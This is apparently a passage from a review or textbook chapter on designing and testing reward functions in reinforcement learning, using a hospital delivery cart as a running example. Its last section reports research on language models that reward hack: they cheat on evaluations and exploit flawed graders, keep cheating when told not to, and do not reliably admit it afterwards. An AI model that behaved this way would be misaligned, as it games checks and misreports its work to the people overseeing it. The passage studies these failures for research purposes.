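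On 12 tabletop tasks for a robot arm, the new method scored 0.95 for following instructions and succeeded 90 percent of the time, while Eureka scored 0.87 and succeeded 87 percent of the time. On four humanoid tasks, the gap in instruction-following scores was larger, at 0.70 to 0.47, but the new method succeeded only 42 percent of the time, slightly less often than Eureka. Detailed human-written rewards scored 0.25 and succeeded 8 percent of the time.

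In the package task, an early version of the reward led the robot to push the package with its torso. The package reached the target, so a success count alone would not have revealed the problem. The video model detected the weak hand contact, and the revised code multiplied the reward for moving the package by a measure of contact with both hands. This is a product reward like those described earlier, and a language model wrote it after identifying the missing factor. Over several rounds, the instruction score rose from 0.30 to 0.68.

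The method takes a lot of computation because every candidate reward needs its own training run. No humans checked the instruction scores. The method also had trouble when the reward for an early step interfered with a later one. In a basketball task, for example, the reward for catching the ball discouraged the robot from exploring throws.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, looked for mistakes in the numbers instead of in videos. Their main tasks were small grid worlds, such as DoorKey, where the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Finishing earns a reward, but an untrained agent hardly ever finishes, so the language model had to add extra rewards to guide it. One of these rewards gave 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent walked in circles and finished only about 5 percent of the time.

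After a short training run, a program compares the agent's reward with its success rate. It flags reward hacking if reward is high but success is low, and flags the hints as too weak if both are low. The language model can then revise its code up to three times. The table gives average success rates over about ten training runs.

| Source of the hints | DoorKey (large) | KeyCorridor | LavaGap |
|---|---|---|---|
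| No hints | 2.3% | 11.7% | 64.4% |
| Human-written | 100% | 29.2% | 63.1% |
| Language model, one attempt | 58.3% | 31.2% | 38.2% |
| Revised using only the numbers | 68.6% | 11.5% | not tested |
| Revised using the numbers and a list of common mistakes | 87.6% | 70.7% | not tested |
| Revised using the numbers, the list and the warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% | 54.4% |

Much of the gain came from the list of common mistakes. When Wang and colleagues gave the language model that list and full instructions for its first attempt, the benefit of revising became uncertain. They tried three models on two tasks, and none of the six differences was statistically significant after they corrected for multiple tests. Writing two candidates and revising them without the list did about as well, with the same number of model calls and training episodes.

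The warnings could also do harm. Two running and hopping tasks had no definition of success, so the program recorded a success rate of zero and reported reward hacking every time. The language model then removed useful parts of the reward. In the hopping task, an agent trained on the simulator's own reward scored 882, while agents trained on the revised rewards with the same total number of episodes scored 525.

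Training an agent on every draft of a reward function may be too slow, or too dangerous outside a simulator. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues avoid this step. Two language models, playing a stakeholder and a facilitator, agree on a short list of measures and write code to calculate each one. For the pandemic task, these might be the share of people in critical condition, the strictness of the rules and hospital capacity. A program then invents runs by drawing random values for these measures and asks for judgements on the most informative pairs. The runs in each pair differ in at most two measures, which should make them easier to compare.

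They tested the method in the pandemic, glucose and traffic simulators that Pan and colleagues had used, with two objectives in each. In one version, a language model, Gemini 3, judged the pairs from a written description of the objective. In the alternative, Gemini 3 wrote the reward directly from the same description. They measured agreement with the true reward using the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, where 1 is perfect.

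Comparisons scored 0.85 and direct writing 0.27 with a realistic description of a glucose objective that put health first. A more detailed description did not help direct writing, which scored 0.21. But when the traffic objective combined speed with safe distances, comparisons scored close to zero and direct writing scored 0.27. Even with the detailed description, comparisons scored only 0.20 on that objective and 0.32 on a pandemic objective that balanced infections against strict rules.

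The researchers did not train agents on the learned rewards, because training in these simulators is slow. As in the parked car example, this coefficient can be high even when the payoff is missing. No people judged the imagined runs either. Still, the method is promising for finding a missing payoff, because researchers can use it to ask about an idle run without waiting for an agent to produce one.

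### Penalties added during training

All these methods set the reward before the final training run, but new faults can appear as the agent improves. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) introduced Dynalize, a method that changes the reward during training. They tested it on a language model that replied to patients as a counsellor and on one that wrote short stories. In both cases the basic reward was a Bradley–Terry score learned from human preferences, which psychologists supplied for the counselling task.

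Every five training steps, a second language model reads 32 recent answers and looks for bad habits among those that the preference score favours. It can add one penalty at a time. A third model checks every answer against the current list, and the reward becomes

preference score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered.

A penalty is removed from the list once none of the sampled answers triggers it. The table compares this method with training on the preference score alone, with quality measured on separate benchmarks.

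| Reward | Counselling, best (1–6) | Counselling, late in training | Stories, best (0–100) | Stories, late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference score alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

Without penalties, the preference score kept rising while quality fell. About 60 percent of the counsellor's replies eventually started with "Okay", and almost all the stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Quality held up much better with penalties.

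Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the preference score. They trained a new scoring model on the original 30,000 comparisons plus about 15,000 that favoured answers without the bad habits. The counsellor exploited the new model too, mostly through different habits, which is a good reason to keep checking for new faults during training.

### Whether more penalties make an agent passive

A growing list of penalties could recreate the problem seen in the cart whose reward depended only on bumps, since the safest answer is one that does very little. Baldo and colleagues note that their list tends to grow because some habits never disappear completely. The counselling run added 20 penalties in 200 steps.

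To match a clean answer, an answer with one penalty needs a preference score 0.5 higher. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this means that people would prefer it about 62 percent of the time. An answer with four penalties needs a score 2 higher, which corresponds to 88 percent. Penalties can also overlap. A separate check is supposed to reject duplicates, but five of the 20 penalties are for some form of explaining too much, so one explanation could trigger several.

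The published examples show some movement in this direction. When a patient described losing patience with someone, the counsellor model trained without penalties suggested pausing for three seconds or stepping away for a minute. The model trained with penalties just asked what had happened in the moment. In all four published pairs, it ended with a question and offered no advice. Four examples are weak evidence, and asking may be the better response. Nobody measured how often either model gave useful advice.

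The counsellor scored higher than the model trained without penalties on all five benchmark criteria, including clinical accuracy and how well it assessed and responded to the patient, so there is no sign in the scores that it became useless. The largest gain was for avoiding repetitive, formulaic language, which many of the penalties target directly. Without that criterion, its average was still 3.89 late in training, compared with 3.60 for the model trained without penalties and 3.79 for that model at its best. However, the patients were simulated, and the judge was a language model whose instructions included guidelines on length, which could favour brief replies.

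The preference score probably keeps the model from becoming passive, because it still rewards answers that people like. If the reward consisted only of penalties, an empty reply would score highest. A designer who adds penalties this way should therefore keep a payoff term and check that it is large enough to outweigh a few minor faults.

### When no reward produces what the user expects

Better questions and better code cannot help if the user misunderstands what the agent can do. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) call a reward misspecified if an agent that maximises it can fail to do what the user expected. They prove that sometimes every reward the user would accept is misspecified.

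In one example, an agent has two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. The user wants the safe state but is mistaken about which switch leads to it. Any reward that looks right to the user will make the agent press the unsafe switch, because the user expects the safe switch to lead to disaster.

This example depends on the reward scoring the switches. In the paper's set-up, rewards are attached to actions, and the agent cannot act after reaching either end state. If the reward could score arrival in the safe state, the same reward would work whichever switch led there. This supports the textbook advice to reward the result and leave the method to the agent. The general limit remains, though, because no reward will make the cart deliver to a ward it cannot reach, even if the hospital expects those deliveries.

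Mechergui and Sreedharan try to recover the user's expectations instead of a single true reward. Their program infers how the user thinks the agent will behave under the written reward. Under that expected behavior, any state the agent always visits might be a goal, and any state it never visits might be forbidden. The program then searches for a plan that satisfies all of these possible expectations in the real setting. If it can't find one, it queries the user about whether particular states matter.

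In five kinds of grid world, with up to 144 squares, it asked between 1.4 and 14.3 questions on average and never violated an expectation. A simplified version of inverse reward design, which could not ask questions, violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average. Because that version skipped the original method's probability calculations, its results are weak evidence against the original.

The guarantee also relies on strong assumptions. The program is given the user's mistaken beliefs about the setting in advance, and the simulated user answered every question correctly. In a real hospital, someone would first have to discover that the staff are wrong about which wards the cart can reach. With that information, the program can at least detect that no plan meets their expectations.

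## How to test a revised reward

A reward with a newly added term can pass every check on paper and still produce a useless agent, so the designer has to train on it and measure the result. For the hospital cart, the test could have six steps:

1. Choose an outcome measure before training and keep it out of the reward. The wards could keep their own record of supplies that arrive on time and bumps that staff notice. If nobody can agree on what to record, the designer should go back to the list of what people care about.
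2. Train several agents that differ only in their random seed, the number that sets the chance events in training. If some work and others stay parked, add up the reward for both kinds of run. If parking earns at least as much as working, revise the reward. If it earns less, improve the training.
3. Compare the agents on the outcome measure with a parked cart and with a simple rule, such as driving a fixed round at 0.4 m/s. If an agent cannot beat both, check its reward against theirs, and revise the reward if it ranks the agent's run higher.
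4. Watch some of the runs, including those with the highest reward. If the agent gets a good result in an unacceptable way, the reward and the outcome measure have both left something out.
5. Repeat the test with a stronger learner, such as a larger network, a longer run or another algorithm. If the reward rises while the outcome gets worse, the reward worked only because the weaker learner could not exploit it.
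6. Repeat it in conditions that played no part in the tuning, such as another floor plan. If the reward ranks a bad run there above a good one, revise it. Otherwise the agent needs more varied training.

After any change to the reward, the designer starts again from step 2. A designer who keeps adjusting the reward until it works on the new floor plan has tuned it to that plan too, and needs another floor plan for the final test.

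The outcome measure has to be separate from the reward because a fault they share would raise both. If the reward and the hospital's record rely on the same door sensor, and that sensor also counts passing trolleys, a cart that performs poorly will look busy in both. In the network-defence study, the count of compromised machines served as a separate measure.

A few good training runs prove little about a revised reward. If 45 percent of runs failed, five runs in a row would still all succeed about 5 percent of the time.

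### Rewards that suit only one algorithm

Many designers skip most of these steps and adjust the reward until the agent's behaviour looks right. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) studied the consequences using Hungry-Thirsty, the small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it is hungry again after any step on which it doesn't eat. At each step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty. The true objective is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent isn't hungry. A reward function assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

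Booth and colleagues gave 30 practitioners, more than half of them PhD students, an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. Participants tried about four rewards each. The researchers then trained agents on all of these rewards with three standard algorithms. They called a participant's final choice overfitted if another reward that person had tried did much better with at least one algorithm. Among the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easiest layouts, 15 (68 percent) had overfitted. One of them had tried a reward that scored 138,092 with an algorithm called DDQN but submitted one that scored 1,031.

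That definition makes overfitting easy to find, because a reward only has to lose with one of three algorithms. Booth and colleagues provide stronger evidence from a larger computer experiment. They scored 5,196 rewards with a single algorithm, then changed only the discount factor, from 0.99 to 0.8, and scored them again. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A reward that did well with one setting had almost no advantage with the other.

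The experiments also show why a designer should retrain after choosing the best-scoring of many rewards, since that choice partly selects for luck. One reward averaged 232,055 with DDQN over ten training runs but only 107 with another algorithm, A2C. Booth and colleagues singled it out because the gap was so extreme. In 30 further runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, so the gap was real but much smaller.

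Booth and colleagues also found that most of the participants' rewards were themselves wrong. They calculated the best policy under each reward, and 53 percent of the rewards failed to express the task in at least one layout. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83 percent of the rewards were valid, but when they were as far apart as possible, only 47 percent were.

One participant's reward gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 for being only one of the two and −0.05 for being both. An agent that stays at the water and drinks earns about 0.5 per step. If the food is nine steps away, the agent can walk there, eat for about ten steps until it gets thirsty and walk back. This trip also averages only about 0.5 per step, and on 61 percent of attempts the agent gets thirsty before it reaches the food. The best policy is therefore to stay at the water and go hungry. If the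 food is three steps away, a successful trip averages about 0.71, so the same reward works. A designer who watched the agent only in this second layout would have had no reason to change the reward.

The cause was usually how people chose the reward values. Most participants (83 percent) rated how good each state was, and only 30 percent mentioned that rewards add up over a run. Nearly all also added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the true objective alone.

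Booth and colleagues recommend defining two rewards, one to state the task and one that the designer can adjust as a training setting. Knox and colleagues proposed the same separation for crash penalties. Someone who tunes the cart's reward weights by watching it drive should also keep a fixed statement of what a delivery and a bump are worth, and use that statement to score every version of the cart.

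### Why a better reward can still fail

An agent can get better for a while and then worse under the same reward, as in the recommender example. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain this with geometry in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, called its occupancy measure. Each policy is then a point, and the possible points form a shape with flat sides and corners. Because the return is a weighted sum of these frequencies, each reward function has one direction in which its return rises fastest. The angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction measures how much the two rewards disagree. At 0 degrees, they rank all policies in the same order.

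For example, a hospital cart can spend its time idling, checking for obstacles or delivering. The hospital values a shift at 2 if the cart spends it entirely on delivering, 1 if entirely on checking and 0 if entirely idle. The designer has added the missing payoff but swapped two of the numbers, so the proxy gives 1 for delivering and 2 for checking. The angle between the two rewards is 60 degrees. Training starts with a policy that acts at random and changes it in whatever direction raises the proxy fastest.

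| Stage of training | Idling | Checking | Delivering | Proxy return | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| No idle time left | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| End | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The cart first uses its idle time for checking, which the hospital also values. Once it has no idle time left, it has reached a side of the shape and can check more only by delivering less. The proxy return then keeps rising, but more slowly, while the true value falls back to where it began.

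A side does not always make the true return fall, and if the angle is small, moving along the side usually still raises it. Karwowski and colleagues prove that, on a path of steepest ascent, the gain in proxy return per unit of distance shrinks as training goes on, which makes a fall more likely later. In their experiments on small artificial worlds, the true return rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of cases. They drew the rewards at random, so we can't infer from this figure how often rewards written by people fail in the same way.

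They also derive a rule for when to stop training. The designer first has to set an upper bound, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training should stop when the gain in proxy return per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the fastest gain possible. Beyond that point, the return would start to fall under at least one possible true reward within θ of the proxy.

In the example, the cart gains at the fastest rate until it reaches the side, and at half that rate afterwards. The sine of 60 degrees is about 0.87, so the rule stops the cart at the side, where a shift is worth 1.33. If the designer had wrongly assumed an angle below 30 degrees, with a sine below 0.5, training would have continued until the cart made no deliveries.

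The rule prevented every fall in the experiments, but it is pessimistic and lost 10 to 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. Karwowski and colleagues suggest it mainly for cases where avoiding a fall is essential. It also can't repair the reward. The cart stops at 1.33, but a shift spent only on deliveries would be worth 2, which the designer could have reached by correcting the two numbers.

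Early stopping helps even less if the proxy omits the payoff. Suppose the proxy gives −1 for delivering, because of the bumps, and 0 for everything else. The angle is then 150 degrees, and the true value falls from the first step, so no amount of training improves on the starting policy.

### Staying close to a policy that works

Designers can also limit how far the agent moves from an existing policy. Much as the test compares the cart with a fixed round, Laidlaw and colleagues judge an agent against a base policy. A proxy's correlation with the true reward holds only for what that policy normally does, so they penalise the agent for departing from it:

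maximise J(π) − λ√χ².

Here J(π) is the proxy return. If the agent spends a share m of its time taking a particular action in a particular state, and the base policy spends a share b, then χ² is the sum of m²/b over all state-action pairs, minus 1. It is zero when the two policies behave identically. In the theory, λ is σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the base policy and r is the correlation. The penalty is therefore zero for a perfectly correlated proxy and larger for a weaker one. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the gain in proxy return over the base policy exceeds the penalty, the true return has risen too.

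Developers of language models commonly use a different penalty, which compares how likely the two policies are to choose each action. This can miss large changes in the outcome. In the glucose simulator, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each dose looks almost the same as the base policy, but the patient's blood sugar drifts far outside the healthy range. (Laidlaw and colleagues treated health as the true reward here and a saving on insulin as the proxy.)

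The table gives the median true return over five training runs. Higher numbers are better, and those for traffic and glucose are in thousands.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on occupancy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

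Both penalties prevented the collapse, but the action penalty did essentially no better than the base policy in the pandemic and glucose tasks. In the traffic and glucose tasks, the occupancy penalty closed about 85 percent of the gap between the base policy and an agent trained on the true reward, but in the pandemic task it closed only 11 percent. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they use the best of several penalty strengths, judged by the true return, which a designer who needs a proxy usually can't measure so easily.

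The main drawback is that an agent held close to a passive policy stays passive. Suppose the cart should spend half its time delivering. If the base policy delivers 40 percent of the time, √χ² is about 0.2. If it delivers 1 percent of the time, √χ² is about 4.9, so the penalty for the same useful behaviour is 24 times as large. If it never delivers, the penalty is infinite. A passive base policy also makes a poor test of the proxy, because it makes too few deliveries for a correlation to show whether the reward values them correctly. The hospital should therefore start from a cart that follows a fixed round or from recordings of a person driving one.

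*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) describes a method that needs no base policy. It gives a reward less weight where several value estimates, or several people's ratings, disagree. This reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6 percent in simulations with artificial raters. However, the method relies on errors in the reward being accompanied by disagreement. If a reward only penalises bumps, every estimate can agree that a parked cart loses nothing, and the method then has no disagreement on which to discount the reward.

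### Reward hacking in language models

Watching the runs is especially important with language models, which can find ways to score well without doing the task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found models doing this in 2025. Its *Progress Report June-August 2025* concludes that the models were aware that users did not want this behaviour and did it anyway.

Telling a model not to cheat had little effect. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reproduces METR's 2025 figures for several versions of the same instructions. The rate of reward hacking was 80 percent with the original wording, 80 percent with a request not to cheat, 70 percent with a request not to reward hack, and 95 percent with a request to use only methods the task's designer probably intended. In a small replication, *Reproducing METR's RE-bench reward hacking results*, OpenAI's o3 model hacked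 the task in all ten runs. An instruction with more context about the situation cut this to three in ten. Wording can therefore matter, but a designer can't rely on it.

By 2026 the problem was large enough to make measurements unreliable. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of the software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success, as it would for an evaluator who looked only at the scores. Leaving out the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400. METR does not regard any of these figures as robust.

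Asking a model whether it cheated is a poor substitute for inspecting what it did. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model tested for cheating tried to cheat at least some of the time, with no clear trend as models became more capable. When asked afterwards, the models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention it either. AISI reads transcripts by hand and uses another model to search for cheating, although that model can miss cases.

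These results come from tests of finished models, so they can't show which training rewards produced the behaviour. To study training directly, Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters in the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test worlds from 2017. In some of these worlds, the agent receives a visible reward while a hidden score measures how well it does what the designer wants. The models were trained on the visible reward.

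One world is a boat race that rewards the agent for stepping onto marked squares in the right direction. The trained models moved back and forth over one square instead of completing laps. The two largest models earned a visible reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0, whereas completing laps would have scored about 50. Larger models, prompts that encouraged exploration and finer credit for individual steps did not solve the problem in the worlds where the researchers tried them.

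A better reward would help with only some of these failures:

| Failure | Cause | Would a revised reward fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| The boat repeats one square | The reward counts squares instead of laps | Yes, if it pays for completed laps |
| An agent takes a forbidden shortcut when its supervisor is absent | The penalty applies only under supervision | Yes, if the penalty can always apply |
| An agent makes dry tomato plants look watered | The agent can alter what the reward measures | No, the designer needs a measurement that the agent can't alter |
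| An agent enters water and ends the run early | Training has not found the better route to the goal | No, reaching the goal already earns more |
| Code passes its tests but fails a person's review | The tests leave out things reviewers care about | Yes, if the designer can measure those things |
| A model passes a coding test without solving the problem | The grader accepts wrong answers | No, the designer has to fix the grader |

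The agent that enters water is another case of poor learning. It loses a point for each step, so it scores higher by ending quickly than by wandering, and highest by reaching the goal. In one of the three training runs with the largest model, the agent found the goal and scored close to the maximum. The failed code reviews come from METR's 2025 report, which describes an agent whose code often passed every test but very rarely passed manual review.

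Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems with a deliberately flawed grader that could give full marks to a wrong solution. They measured accuracy with separate, reliable tests.

| Training | Correct solutions | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 0% |
| Reward only | 45.4% | 49.8% |
| Reward and the usual penalty on actions | 40.7% | 0% |
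| Reward and a penalty on changes to default behaviour | 44.2% | 0.2% |

The figures are for the system prompt used in training, a standing instruction to act as a programmer. The hacking also spread to other prompts, reaching 53.6 percent under one that explicitly forbade it. The usual penalty stopped the hacking but kept little of the gain in accuracy, a drawback Laidlaw and colleagues also found in two of their simulators. Zhao and colleagues devised the other penalty, which compares the model with its original version only when it answers without a special system prompt. This left the model freer to improve as a programmer. Accuracy varied by several points between training runs, so the differences in accuracy are uncertain, but the difference in hacking is far too large to be chance.

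Neither penalty repaired the grader, which would still have given full marks to a wrong solution. Such penalties are useful against flaws that nobody has found yet. Changing the reward's terms or weights can increase the incentive to exploit a known flaw. If the cart can set off the ward's door sensor without delivering anything, a higher reward per delivery also increases the reward for false deliveries, so the hospital has to fix the sensor.
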